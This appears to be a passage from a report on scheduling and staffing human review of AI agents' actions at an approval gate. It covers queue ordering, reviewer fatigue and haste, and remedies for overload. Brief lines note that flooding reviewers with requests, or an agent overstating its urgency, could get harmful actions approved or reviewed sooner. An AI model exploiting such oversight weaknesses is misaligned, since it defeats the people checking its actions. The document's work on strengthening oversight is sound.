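Someone has to estimate the service time before the reviewer opens the request, but the estimate can be rough. If the software misclassifies one in five long requests as short, the average wait in this example rises only from 11 minutes to about 12. If its estimates are unrelated to the true lengths, the average wait returns to 30 minutes, the same as when the reviewer answers requests in order of arrival.

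The holding cost should again come from a person's records, because an agent that overstates its urgency gets its reviews sooner and makes other agents wait longer.

Smith's rule also assumes that waiting costs a flat rate per minute. Suppose the payment incurs a $50 late fee unless the reviewer decides it within four minutes. Under Smith's order, the reviewer decides it after five minutes, and the total cost is $132, including the fee. Deciding the payment first costs $85 in total. A company with many deadlines therefore needs to check the order for missed deadlines as well as sort by the ratio.

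Low-priority requests can wait a very long time. Suppose a reviewer receives 14 urgent and four routine requests an hour, all with an average service time of three minutes. If the reviewer answers them in order of arrival, they all wait 27 minutes on average. If urgent requests always go first, they wait an average of nine minutes and routine ones wait 90. If urgent requests rise to 20 an hour, they take up all the reviewer's time and the routine backlog grows without limit.

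A common remedy is to raise a request's priority as it waits. One formula adds the waiting time to the service time and divides the sum by the service time. A script that takes 12 minutes to review and has waited an hour scores 72/12, or 6, so it goes ahead of a payment that takes two minutes to review and has waited eight, which scores 5. If harm grows at a constant rate while a request waits, this raises the average harm. It makes more sense when long waits do extra harm, for example because the data behind a request go out of date.

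### An index for helping robots

Helping before anyone asks is sometimes worthwhile. In *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance*, Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues (2021) studied delivery robots that drive through a city from one waypoint to the next. A robot can usually manage alone, but it may get stuck in a fault that only a human operator can clear. An operator can help only one robot at a time, either by freeing a stuck robot or by steering a working one through a difficult stretch.

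Choosing which request to answer first is a restless bandit problem. A bandit problem, named after slot machines, involves repeatedly choosing among several options, and in a restless one the options keep changing even when nobody chooses them. For example, a robot without an operator may reach its next waypoint or get stuck. The number of possible situations grows exponentially with the number of robots, so finding the best assignment of operators to robots quickly becomes impractical.

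Dahiya and colleagues therefore consider one robot at a time. They add a penalty λ to each step of help, much like the price of a review under a fixed budget. The robot's Whittle index is the penalty at which helping it now and leaving it alone are equally good. The operators help the robots with the highest positive indices.

A simple case shows how the index relates to the cμ rule. Suppose a stuck robot costs c per step, and an operator frees it with probability u in each step, after which it finishes its job at no further cost. Let γ be the discount factor, the weight of next step's costs relative to this step's. Leaving the robot stuck forever costs c/(1 − γ), and helping until it is free costs (c + λ)/(1 − γ + γu). The two are equal when

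λ = cuγ/(1 − γ)

The factor γ/(1 − γ) is the same for every robot, so the ranking depends only on c × u, as in the cμ rule. The index extends that rule to robots that are still working but may soon get stuck.

The index exists only if raising the charge never makes help worthwhile in a situation where it wasn't before. This condition can fail because the charge also applies to future help. If faults are frequent and slow to clear, a higher charge may be a reason to steer a robot now and avoid many charged steps of repair later. Dahiya and colleagues derive two inequalities that guarantee an index exists if they hold for every waypoint. They always hold if an operator can drive a stuck robot straight to its next waypoint. If the operator must first reset the robot, they hold when faults are not too likely and resets are not too slow.

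These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. With a discount factor of 0.99, 940 of 1,000 randomly generated cases had a valid index, but only 452 met the conditions. An organisation whose case does not meet them should therefore check directly whether the index exists before giving up on the method.

In simulations with up to four robots and two operators, the index policy performed within a factor of 1.13 of the optimum. In tests with up to 25 robots, it did better than three simpler approaches, the worst of which helped only robots that were already stuck and picked among them at random. With nine robots and three operators, choosing which robots to help from stored indices took under two millionths of a second, while a policy that looked two steps ahead took about a minute.

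The simulations assumed known probabilities and identical operators who could switch robots at every step without losing time. A reviewer who leaves a long script halfway through has to reread part of it later, so an approval queue should recalculate priorities only between reviews.

### Robots that learn from the help they get

Helping a robot can also make it need less help later. In *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022), all the robots in a fleet run the same control program, which learns from every human intervention. The value of helping one robot therefore includes what the whole fleet learns.

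The method gives each robot a priority score and assigns free supervisors to the robots with the highest scores. A supervisor stays with a robot for a minimum time to avoid constant switching, and a robot with a score of zero gets no help even if a supervisor is free. The version Hoque and colleagues propose puts stuck robots first, then those whose program is uncertain about what to do, then those at risk of getting stuck. At the start of training, it leaves stuck robots idle so supervisors can spend their time teaching.

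In simulations with 100 robots and 10 supervisors, this version completed more tasks per unit of supervisors' time than the other methods on all three test tasks. Hoque and colleagues report an advantage of up to 8.8 times. But the simulated supervisors were trained programs that always acted the same way in a given situation. In a test with four real robot arms and two people, the advantage was small. Hoque and colleagues suggest this is partly because people choose arbitrarily between equally good moves, which makes the robots' program uncertain even when it needs no help.

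Ranking requests in an approval queue by a model's uncertainty could be the same mistake, because a person's answer doesn't always improve the result when the model is uncertain.

### Agents that can search while they wait

A stuck robot can only wait for an operator, but the agents that Wang and colleagues studied can also search old records for a missing requirement, such as a delivery deadline. Their tasks may include work that they can do without the requirement, such as comparing suppliers' prices.

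In each period, an agent can either search or do one unit of independent work, and it can also send a question. The person is available in each period with a fixed probability and answers at most one question. Every unfinished task has a delay cost per period, and each search, question sent and answer has its own cost.

Each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the records contain the requirement, and that each search has a 50% chance of finding it if it is there. The first search then has a 30% chance of success. The next search has a 21% chance after one failure and a 2% chance after five.

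Now suppose the agent has no independent work left and has already sent its question. A successful search saves the cost of an answer and the expected wait. If each answer costs 1, each period of delay costs 1 and the person is available half the time, the saving is 1 + 2, or 3. A search that costs 0.1 is then worthwhile if its chance of success exceeds 3.3%, so the agent should stop after five failures. If sending the question costs 1, the agent should send it immediately and search while it waits, but if sending it costs 8, the agent should do so only after three failed searches.

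### Why an agent with other work may ask sooner

An agent with plenty to do might seem to have less reason to ask early. Wang and colleagues prove that the opposite can be true. In their example, one search shows for certain whether the records contain the requirement, which they do half the time. A search costs 0.1, and sending a question, answering it and each period of delay cost 1 each. The person is available half the time. Their formulas give these expected total costs:

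| Work left besides the missing requirement | Search first | Ask at once |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One period | 3.60 | 3.55 |

An agent with nothing else to do should search first, because a search might finish the task without using the person's time, but an agent with work left should ask at once. If the person answers immediately, the answer arrives while the agent does work it had to do anyway, whereas a search would delay that work. More generally, when agents could search repeatedly, adding a unit of work raised the expected number of human answers in at least 88% of the settings that Wang and colleagues examined.

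The result also depends on whether the agent can withdraw its question. If the person turns out to be unavailable, the agent searches for the requirement and cancels the question if it finds it. If the agent can't cancel, asking immediately costs 4.00 in the example, so it should search first.

Withdrawal lowers the total cost from 3.60 to 3.55, but it raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%. Sending questions costs 0.50 more and answering them costs 0.25 more, while faster completion saves 0.75 and fewer searches save 0.05. In wider tests with repeated searches, withdrawal reduced total cost in every setting and increased the number of answers in 19–40% of them. A company that judges its agents by how rarely they ask might therefore disable a useful feature.

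### Why the best order depends on all the requests

Smith's rule gives each request a score based only on its own cost and length, and the Whittle index depends only on one robot's situation. When agents can search, no score of this kind is always right. Wang and colleagues show this with three tasks that have no independent work left:

| Task | Delay cost per period | Chance that a search finds the requirement |
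|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

The person is available in every period. Each search costs 0.01, and sending and answering a question cost 0.05 each.

If A and B are the only requests, the person should answer A first while B's agent searches. The expected total cost is then 6.10, compared with 6.135 for answering B first.

Adding C reverses the order, so answering B first now has the lower expected cost. In the first period, the three tasks have a delay cost of 5.5, and one answer and one search bring the total to 5.61. If the person answers B while A's agent searches, there is a 75% chance that only C is left, which adds 0.6, and a 25% chance that A and C are left, which adds 5.2. The expected total is 7.36. If the person answers A while B's agent searches, there is a 10% chance that only C is left, which again adds 0.6, and a 90% chance that B and C both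 need an answer, which adds 2.2. The expected total is 7.65.

The most urgent task should therefore wait, because its agent will probably solve the problem alone and leave the reviewer free for C. A's score would have to be higher than B's when C is absent and lower when C is present, even though A and B are unchanged.

### The Pairwise Coordination Policy

Finding the best plan for many tasks takes too long because the number of possible situations grows exponentially with the number of tasks. Wang and colleagues propose an approximation, the Pairwise Coordination Policy (PCP), which solves each task alone and each pair of tasks exactly. It estimates the total cost by adding the single-task costs and the pairwise prices from the previous section.

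In every period, PCP compares possible plans for which agents search, work or ask, and which agent the person answers. It adds each plan's immediate cost to the estimated cost of the situation likely to follow, and picks the plan with the lowest total. With 48 tasks, PCP must solve 1,128 pairs of tasks in advance, and each decision then takes 44 milliseconds.

PCP is optimal when at most two tasks still lack their requirement. When no search can succeed and the person must answer every question, its cost is at most twice the optimum. It was optimal in 175 of 180 tests of this kind, and its cost was never more than 6% above the optimum. When searches can still succeed, there is no general guarantee. Wang and colleagues give a test that can certify a particular case, but running it takes about as much computation as finding the optimal plan.

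Comparing questions only in pairs can miss a shortage that affects a larger group. Suppose 12 tasks each have nine periods of work left, and the reviewer can answer one question per period. Any two questions can wait without delaying either task, so every pairwise price is zero at first. But the reviewer can't answer all 12 in the last few periods. If PCP postpones questions whenever two plans look equally good, the total delay is 163 instead of the optimal 114. Wang and colleagues avoid this by having PCP break ties in favor of the plan that answers a question.

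Wang and colleagues also tested three simpler rules on the 864 simulated groups from the previous section. The groups varied in the amount of independent work, the person's availability, and the cost and success rate of searches.

| Rule | Average cost above the optimum | Worst case | Average saving from using PCP instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCP | 0.07% | 1.9% | – |
| Each agent plans alone | 1.24% | 21% | 1.1% |
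| Always ask, most urgent first | 30.9% | 236% | 18.2% |
| Work, search once, then ask | 43.1% | 138% | 28.7% |
| Always ask, in random order | 58.8% | 331% | 30.6% |

The savings of 18–31% are relative to very simple rules. Agents that plan carefully but ignore one another achieve almost all of this improvement, so in small groups, deciding well between searching and asking matters much more than coordinating the agents. Coordination matters more in larger groups, as the previous section described. The rule of always asking had a cost 6.3% above the optimum when the person was always available and 60.1% above it when they were available a quarter of the time.

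In the case study with language-model agents, GPT-6.1 Sol carried out every step of the purchasing tasks. Each agent had to choose the cheapest of four suppliers that could deliver within an unstated time limit. Each search returned six documents, most or all of them misleading, such as outdated limits and suppliers' own recommendations. The agents made no mistakes, recognising all 91 searches that contained the right limit and rejecting all 276 that didn't.

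PCP had the lowest average cost in all four settings, though in one it tied with two other rules. When the person was rarely available and the search cost was low, it cost 27% less than always asking and 24% less than searching once. When the person was rarely available and the search cost was high, agents that planned alone never searched, because a 24% chance of success didn't justify the search cost for a single task. Under PCP, each group made 3.6 searches on average and asked three questions instead of four. No agent misread a document, so the case study tests coordination but not what happens when agents wrongly believe they have found an answer.

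### From questions to approvals

The model assumes that every answer and every successful search is correct, and that no agent acts on a guess. Using it also requires knowing how likely searches are to succeed and how often the person is available. In the model, the person's availability in one period doesn't affect their availability in the next, whereas real people often answer several questions in a row. One central controller also needs access to the state of every task, which is difficult when departments run their own agents.

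The biggest difference between the model and an approval gate is that an agent at the gate can't get permission by searching. If only a person can settle each request, and no agent has other work on its task, the model's best order is highest delay cost first. This is Smith's rule again, since all answers in the model take the same time. For pure approvals, a company can therefore rank requests individually and doesn't need PCP.

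If the clean-up agent can spend the next 30 minutes writing tests that the task needs anyway, a 20-minute wait for approval doesn't delay the task. The queue should treat that request's holding cost as zero until the other work runs out, and put requests from agents that have already stopped ahead of it. The agent should still submit the request early, so that the reviewer can decide it during a quiet spell.

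The agent should also be able to cancel a request. While the script waits, the agent might find a safer method that needs no approval, such as marking the duplicates instead of deleting them. Cancelling the request could then save a reviewer three minutes of reading. The gate has to void the cancelled request completely, or a reviewer who already has it open could approve a deletion the task no longer needs.

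## What heavy load does to the quality of review

The reviewer in the running example stops every harmful action, whether it is the first request of the day or the hundredth. Real reviewers may miss more when they are overloaded, and the gate's own deferrals determine how loaded they are. Each deferral therefore delays other requests and may also make the reviewer less likely to judge them correctly, an effect the earlier sections left out.

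If the loss that remains after review rises with load, the value of reviewing the clean-up script depends partly on how many other actions the gate has deferred that day. A classifier can't estimate that value from the script alone.

Heavy load can make reviews worse by tiring reviewers or by making them hurry. A tired reviewer misses things even when nobody is waiting, and needs rest to recover. A reviewer who hurries because the queue is long may not be tired, and can slow down as soon as the queue clears.

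### Fatigue that builds up over a session

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* presents FALCON, a method for dividing classification tasks between a model and a person who gets tired. The person's accuracy depends on n, the number of cases they have already handled in the session. It rises at first as they warm up, and after the peak it follows a falling S-shaped curve:

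w(n) = w_base + (w_peak − w_base) / (1 + e^(k(n − m)))

Here w_peak is the highest accuracy, w_base is the accuracy of an exhausted person, m is the number of cases at which half the decline has happened, and k sets how steep the decline is. In one of the paper's example settings, accuracy starts at 90%, peaks at 100% and falls no lower than 70%. For a session of 200 cases, the formula gives 98% after 50 cases, 85% after 75 and 72% after 100.

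Giving the person a case therefore affects every later case. FALCON accounts for this by basing each decision on both the current case and n, the number of cases already sent to the person. Reinforcement learning trains the system to maximise the number of right answers over the whole session, so it may give the model a case that the person would judge slightly better, to save the person's attention for later cases.

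The training also sets a lower and an upper limit on the person's workload, for example 55% and 65% of cases. If the system defers too much, a penalty on each deferral rises, much as λ does under a review budget. If it defers too little, a second penalty pushes it to defer more.

The experiments used four image datasets, with simulated experts whose accuracy followed the curve. The score was accuracy averaged over all divisions of the work, from the expert deciding everything to the model deciding everything. FALCON scored highest on all four datasets, 0.9 to 3.0 points above the best competing method. The next table shows its scores on one of them, CIFAR-100, for three patterns of fatigue, with every method trained on the pattern it was tested on.

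| Simulated expert | FALCON | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Stays above 80% accuracy | 79.6 | 78.8 |
| Tires at a normal rate | 76.9 | 73.1 |
| Falls from above 90% to below 50% within 80 cases | 72.4 | 67.4 |

The advantage grows with fatigue, which suggests that it comes from tracking the expert's workload. When experts tired, sharing the work with the model did better than either working alone, because the model took some of the cases and left the expert fresher for the rest. Sharing brought no gain over the better of the two if the expert stayed accurate.

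These simulated experts never recover during a session, so a break would not improve their accuracy. Every case is equally tiring, and a tired expert is as likely to get an easy image wrong as a hard one. The settings also define the start of the decline as a fraction of the session's length, so the benchmark can't be used to estimate how many approvals a person can do before their judgement suffers.

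### When more deferrals let more damage through

Turan applied the same idea to approval of agents' actions. His simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a capacity of C reviews. Each further review lowers the chance of catching one by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%:

r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

He passed his 125 labelled actions through a gate with different cutoffs on the risk score. Of these actions, 83 should be blocked or run only with approval. A dangerous action gets through if the gate runs it unreviewed or if the tired reviewer approves it.

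| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through when escalating everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating everything lets through 13 to 17 percentage points more danger than escalating the best share does. But Turan tested no people, and he says this shape follows directly from the fatigue curve he assumed. The levels are also uncertain. He considers them too low, since real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh, and the levels depend on the order of the actions. If the dangerous actions were spread evenly through the list, his formula would give about 61%, 52% and 36% for escalating everything.

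In this model, extra reviews reduce protection only when harmless requests use up the reviewer's fresh attention before dangerous ones arrive. Fatigue alone isn't enough, because even an exhausted reviewer catches one dangerous action in five. If the gate's risk scores were unrelated to danger, the best policy in the model would be to escalate everything.

In the running example, one agent brings 160 actions to the gate in an eight-hour day. The next table shows how much the fatigue curve could matter for that agent, using Turan's formula with a capacity of 50 and leaving out delay.

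| Reviews a day | Deferral threshold | Loss avoided if the reviewer never tires | Loss avoided if the reviewer tires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $11.60 | $1,080 | $1,080 |
| 74 | $7.70 | $1,310 | $1,200 |
| 118 | $3 | $1,540 | $1,030 |
| 160 | $0 | $1,600 | $880 |

A reviewer who tires prevents the most loss at 74 reviews a day. The fixed threshold of $8.80, chosen in an earlier section for its effect on delay alone, results in 66 reviews a day and prevents at least 99% as much loss. A company that already limits deferrals to keep waits short may therefore gain little more from modelling fatigue.

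With 16 agents, extra reviews no longer cause net harm in this calculation. The loss avoided keeps rising up to 160 reviews a day, the most the reviewer has time for. At that point the threshold is still about $28, and catching even one in five such actions is worth the extra fatigue. Whether more oversight can make a system less safe therefore depends on the 20% minimum and the number of dangerous actions awaiting review, as well as on fatigue.

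Fatigue also changes the order in which the reviewer should answer requests. The previous section's ranking did not account for risk. If the reviewer's judgement will be worse in an hour, they should answer the most dangerous requests earlier, unless delaying the others would do more harm than the better judgement would prevent.

All of this also gives anyone who wants a harmful action approved a reason to raise the load deliberately.

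### Reading less because others are waiting

A fresh reviewer may also have good reason to read less carefully when the queue is long. Bartolucci and Vivo model a person who checks AI output, starting with an estimate of the probability π that it contains an error. Each extra minute of checking removes a constant fraction of the remaining risk, so the first minutes catch the most. If an escaped error costs K and a minute of the reviewer's time costs θ, the reviewer should choose the checking time r that minimises

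θr + Kπe^(−κr)

where κ measures how quickly checking finds errors. The first term is the cost of the time and the second is the expected loss from errors that remain. Setting the derivative to zero gives

r = ln(κKπ/θ) / κ

This is positive only if π is above θ/(κK). The reviewer should pass anything less risky than that threshold without checking it, and the threshold rises in proportion to θ.

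Bartolucci and Vivo set θ according to the delay that checking causes to other tasks, so θ rises with congestion. To see how strong the effect could be, suppose each minute of reading halves the chance of missing a mistake in the clean-up script, which carries an expected loss of $40. The reviewer chooses how long to read the script, while all other reviews take three minutes on average. Each minute of reading costs $1 for the script's own delay and $1 for every other request it holds up.

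| Utilisation | Cost per minute when reading begins | Smallest expected loss worth any reading | Best reading time for the script | Expected loss that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $2.00 | $2.90 | 3.2 minutes | $4.40 |
| 60% | $3.30 | $4.70 | 2.6 minutes | $6.60 |
| 70% | $6.40 | $9.30 | 1.8 minutes | $11 |
| 80% | $17 | $25 | 0.6 minutes | $26 |
| 90% | $82 | $118 | None | $40 |

At 80% utilisation, the reviewer's best response is to glance at the script for 38 seconds, which leaves almost two-thirds of the risk in place. At 90%, the reviewer should approve it unread. Waiting in the queue then delays the script without reducing the risk, so the gate should not have deferred it.

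The reviewer in this calculation minimises the company's total cost at every load and is never tired or lazy. Telling the reviewer to read more carefully would therefore raise that cost unless the number of requests also fell. The calculation assumes that the reviewer can choose only how long to read. If they could also leave risky requests for a quieter hour, the best reading times under heavy load would be longer.

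### Why congestion and checking affect each other

The table holds utilisation fixed, but reading less also changes the load. It shortens each review, which helps the queue, but it also lets more errors through, and some of those return to the same people as repair work. Bartolucci and Vivo therefore look for a value of the cost θ at which reviewers, responding to that cost, produce just enough congestion to justify it.

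In their illustration, tasks arrive at a constant rate, but a larger share of the AI's drafts look risky in the second version than in the first. Risky drafts take more checking and cause more rework, so utilisation rises from 50% to 62% and the average wait more than doubles. The threshold for checking a draft rises from an error risk of 10.6% to 32.9%. Reviewers therefore check a draft with a 20% risk in the first version but not in the second, where errors are more common.

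This example changes the risk of the drafts, not the number of tasks. Bartolucci and Vivo expect more arrivals to raise the threshold too, but say this is not automatic, because review length and the amount of rework change at the same time. They also find that more than one value of θ can be consistent. A team could then settle into either a state with short queues and careful checks or one where long queues discourage checking and escaped errors keep the queues long. They report the least congested state, which a team starting with a light load would naturally reach.

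### When faster average work lengthens the queue

Rework also explains how a team can spend less time per task and still make everyone wait longer. If checking takes r hours, an error escapes with probability p(r) and a repair takes μ hours on average, each task uses

r + p(r) × μ

hours of human attention. Most tasks need only the check, and a few need a long repair as well. By the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, this unevenness lengthens waits even if the average falls.

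Bartolucci and Vivo compare doing tasks by hand with checking an AI's drafts. Let τ be the mean time per task, c² its squared coefficient of variation and ρ the utilisation, with H for work by hand and A for AI-assisted work. The AI-assisted queue has the longer average wait when

(1 + c_A²)/(1 + c_H²) > (τ_H/τ_A)² × (1 − ρ_A)/(1 − ρ_H)

The left side measures how much more uneven the AI-assisted work is. The right side combines the average time saved with the capacity this frees, which is most valuable when the manual team is close to overload.

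In the paper's example, work by hand takes one hour on average with little variation, so c_H² is 0.10. Checking a draft takes half an hour, but 15% of drafts later need repairs, which raises the mean to 51 minutes and gives a c_A² of 1.25. If the manual team is busy half the time, the left side (2.05) exceeds the right (1.59), so AI raises the average wait from 33 minutes to 42. Once the manual team is busy more than about 76% of the time, AI shortens the wait.

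The same comparison applies to careful and hasty approvals. Suppose the reviewer in the running example cuts the average reading time from 3 minutes to 1.5, and one request in 100 later needs an hour of repairs by the same reviewer. Including repairs, the average work per request falls from 3 minutes to 2.1. The average wait before review still rises from 4.5 minutes to 7.3 at 12 requests an hour, but it falls from 57 minutes to 20 at 19 requests an hour.

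Rushing therefore shortens the queue just when the reviewer is most overloaded, so it is tempting, even though the damage from missed errors may far outweigh the time saved. If a different team repairs the database, rushing shortens the reviewer's own queue at any load, and a dashboard that covers only the approval queue will show an improvement. Bartolucci and Vivo warn that AI looks artificially cheap when the measured workflow leaves out the repair work. Their results come entirely from a model, without field data.

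### Stopping before the checks are complete

A reviewer usually makes several separate checks, such as counting the rows that a script would delete and looking for a recent backup. Alizamir, de Véricourt and Sun (2013), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion*, studied a similar process in services that use imperfect tests to diagnose customers while others wait. The best policy is to keep testing while the probability that the customer is of a given type lies within a certain interval, and to stop once it falls outside, when the provider is sure enough to decide.

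The interval should shrink as the queue grows, so the provider accepts more doubt when many people are waiting. This agrees with Bartolucci and Vivo's result that congestion justifies less checking. In their model, anything unchecked goes through, but a provider who stops testing early can choose either diagnosis. Similarly, a busy reviewer could reject a doubtful action without finishing the checks. Rejecting the action prevents any damage it would have caused, but the agent may respond with another request that needs review.

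Alizamir and colleagues also found that the provider should sometimes choose a diagnosis that contradicts the test results. Suppose 5% of one kind of deletion are harmful, and a quick check flags 80% of the harmful ones and 20% of the others. A flagged deletion then has only a 17% chance of being harmful. The reviewer would check again if there were no queue, but may have to decide immediately if the queue is long. In that case, the reviewer should approve the deletion despite the flag if a wrong approval is as bad as a wrong rejection, but reject it if a wrong approval is ten times as bad.

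Alizamir and colleagues also find that the interval should be smaller when the two types are close to equally plausible at the outset. This means the provider should be more willing to stop testing in the cases where they initially know least. All of these effects disappear without congestion, according to the paper.

### What people do under load

The human evidence for fatigue comes mostly from other kinds of work. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* compares its assumed fatigue curve with a published record of radiologists reading mammograms, whose rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive readings. The paper's method, FALCON, still outperformed the competing methods when simulated experts followed that decline on a different set of images. But the record showed no warm-up phase, and its 12-point fall is smaller than the 20 to 40 points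 that the benchmark's own experts could lose on the same images. The record therefore supports the direction of the assumed curve better than the size of the decline.

Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, described in the first section, is closer to an approval gate. Those testers caught about 17% of dangerous actions early in a session, before their performance dropped. Turan's simulated reviewer still catches 20% when completely exhausted, so his curve seems far too high for people like them, though professional reviewers who know the system may do much better.

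The drop may also have causes other than tiredness. People who have approved dozens of harmless commands may learn to expect that the next one is harmless too. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue" as a state in which users who keep approving prompts stop paying close attention to them. Tiredness, habit or boredom could cause this, and the cause matters because rest would help a tired reviewer but might do little for one who has stopped expecting danger.

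The most direct evidence on haste is a laboratory experiment. *Mismanaging Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion* tested whether people follow the best stopping rules when further tests improve a diagnosis but lengthen the queue. Participants stopped testing too soon when congestion was low and more testing would have caused little delay. They didn't stop soon enough when congestion was so high that they should have decided without a test or before a result arrived. As a result, their diagnoses were less accurate and their congestion costs higher than under the best rules.

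If reviewers behave the same way, the table of reading times above exaggerates how much load affects them. They would read the script for less than 3.2 minutes in a quiet hour and for more than 38 seconds in a busy one. Heavy load would then reduce accuracy less than the theory predicts and lengthen waiting times more. But the experiment's participants faced a controlled task, and real reviewers could hurry more if a manager complains about the backlog.

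Company records fit more than one explanation. The firm where human review became rarer as output grew may have been rationing attention sensibly, or its reviewers may have been unable to keep up. The longer reviews at the firms in Chen and Stratton's study suggest that reviewers weren't rushing, but if the changes were also harder, reviewers could have spent longer on each one and still hurried.

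### A study that could separate fatigue from haste

Turan suggests fitting his reliability curve to real reviewers. To be useful, such a study would have to vary the number of requests a person has already reviewed separately from the number still waiting, because the two often rise together on a busy day at an ordinary gate.

Reviewers could work through sessions of 100 realistic requests, some with an almost empty queue and others with 20 requests visibly waiting. The researchers would plant a harmful action at a random place in each half of the session and make sure the gate could not execute it. They would record whether the reviewer caught it, how long they spent reading it and how many harmless actions they rejected.

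If fatigue is the main cause, reviewers will miss more in the second half of a session even when the queue is short. If haste is the main cause, they will read faster and miss more whenever the queue is long, including at the start of a session. Clearing the queue halfway through some sessions would also help distinguish the two, because reviewers should stop rushing at once but still be tired.

The planted actions have to be rare, or reviewers will be unusually alert, so the study needs a lot of reviewing time. By a standard calculation, it needs about 82 planted actions on each side of the comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 60%. At two per session, the total of 164 would take 82 sessions, or 8,200 requests, which is about 410 hours of reviewing at three minutes per request. The same sessions can test both causes if half of them have long queues,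 but differences between reviewers would raise the number of sessions needed.

Comparing catch rates in busy and quiet hours at an existing gate would be easier but misleading. Bartolucci and Vivo point out that busy periods often bring harder and riskier cases, so reviewers might miss more then even if load had no effect on their judgement. A company could avoid this problem by planting the same harmless test copies of dangerous requests in both busy and quiet hours.

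## What can be done when requests exceed capacity

If two agents both use the $3 threshold from the fixed-cost rule, they send about 30 requests an hour to a reviewer who can decide 20. The backlog grows by ten an hour, whatever order the reviewer works in. Raising the threshold is the quickest remedy. At the joint threshold of $13.40, the agents send about ten requests an hour and the net saving is $179 an hour, but actions worth less than $13.40 run unreviewed. Other remedies can keep more actions under review.

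### Adding reviewers

Thirty reviews an hour at three minutes each are 90 minutes of work, enough to keep 1.5 people busy. Two reviewers with a common queue can therefore keep up, with a mean response time of 6.9 minutes. The square-root staffing rule gives a quick estimate of how many more are worth having:

reviewers = R + β√R

Here R is the number of people the work would keep fully busy, and the company chooses β, setting it higher if waiting is expensive compared with reviewers' time. With R = 1.5 and β = 1, the rule gives 2.7, which rounds to three reviewers. A third reviewer cuts the response time to 3.5 minutes and saves about $100 an hour in holding cost.

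The square root comes from the randomness of arrivals. If every request found a free reviewer, the number of reviews under way would follow a Poisson distribution with mean R and standard deviation √R. Spare reviewers have to absorb these swings, which grow more slowly than the workload. The next table uses β = 1.

| Requests an hour | Reviewers fully busy (R) | Reviewers needed | Utilisation | Requests that have to wait | Mean response time |
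|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 33% | 4.0 minutes |
| 80 | 4 | 6 | 67% | 28% | 3.4 minutes |
| 500 | 25 | 30 | 83% | 25% | 3.2 minutes |
| 2,000 | 100 | 110 | 91% | 24% | 3.1 minutes |

The smallest pool needs spare capacity equal to its workload, while the largest needs spare capacity of only 10%. But the rule assumes that requests arrive independently. If they arrive in groups of four, the standard deviation is about 58% larger, and the pool of 30 needs eight spare reviewers instead of five. If one fault makes every agent send a request at once, the burst grows in proportion to the number of agents, so a large pool loses its advantage.

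A company that hires more reviewers should also reset its threshold. With two reviewers, the net saving is about $184 an hour at a $3 threshold and $259 at a $6.80 threshold. The first figure is barely more than the saving with one reviewer and a $13.40 threshold. New reviewers who don't know the systems will also take longer on each review at first.

### Pausing or slowing agents

Hiring takes weeks, while a company can pause an agent at once. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework written for the Australian government, recommend setting a maximum sustainable load per reviewer for each risk tier and time period. When requests exceed it, the system must add delay, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. The framework tracks six measures:

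- the age of requests in the queue
- approvals per hour
- dwell time, or how long reviewers spend on a request
- the escalation rate
- the override rate
- the share of planted errors that reviewers catch

The framework gives no numerical limits, so each company has to find its own. In the running example, 16 requests an hour would be a reasonable limit, because waits grow steeply beyond it. Measuring how long reviewers spend on each request and planting errors help detect skimming. Another check in the framework is to have people judge past requests without time pressure, then compare their answers with what reviewers catch under a normal load.

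Mitchell and colleagues support planting errors for reviewers to catch, and suggest that missing one could trigger a break or a change of task. They warn that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, which employers could misuse to rate staff.

Suppose the overload has lasted two hours, leaving 20 undecided requests. Pausing one of the two agents clears them in just under four hours, and pausing both clears them in one hour. Running both agents at half speed shortens the queue as much as pausing one, but it delays urgent and routine tasks alike.

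Pausing some agents loses little work if agents stop at each deferral. In the earlier example, 10 such agents did over four-fifths as much work as 20, with far shorter waits. The company should pause agents between tasks, so that they don't leave a change half finished, and restart them one at a time to avoid a new burst of requests.

### When nobody answers

An expiry rule limits how long a request can wait. When time runs out, the gate can deny the action, execute it or fall back to a safer one.

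Expiry stops the backlog from growing forever, but it is a poor way to select which actions go without review. With 30 requests an hour and one reviewer, nearly ten requests must expire each hour, however long the time limit is. If the gate then executes those actions, the expected loss is about $125 an hour, because reviewing each one would have been worth $13 on average. Raising the threshold for review to $6.90 would also leave 20 requests an hour, but the expected loss from the extra unreviewed actions would be only $47 an hour.

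The best rule for a single request depends on how easy the action is to undo and how much delay costs:

| | Delay costs little | Delay costs a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo | Keep waiting, then deny | Execute, and check afterwards |
| Hard to undo | Keep waiting, then deny | Take a safer action and alert another reviewer |

A safer action for the clean-up script is to mark the duplicates without deleting them. If a faulty program is corrupting records, the safer action might be to suspend it instead of shutting it down. Someone has to approve these fallbacks in advance, because nobody will be there to review them when the request expires.

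A long wait alone does not justify executing a request. In the M/M/1 model at 80% utilisation, a request that has already waited 30 minutes will wait another 15 on average, the same as a new one. But getting no answer may mean that the reviewer has left. If there was a 5% chance of that when the agent submitted the request, it rises to 28% after 30 minutes without an answer and 74% after an hour. The gate should therefore try another reviewer before it applies any expiry rule.

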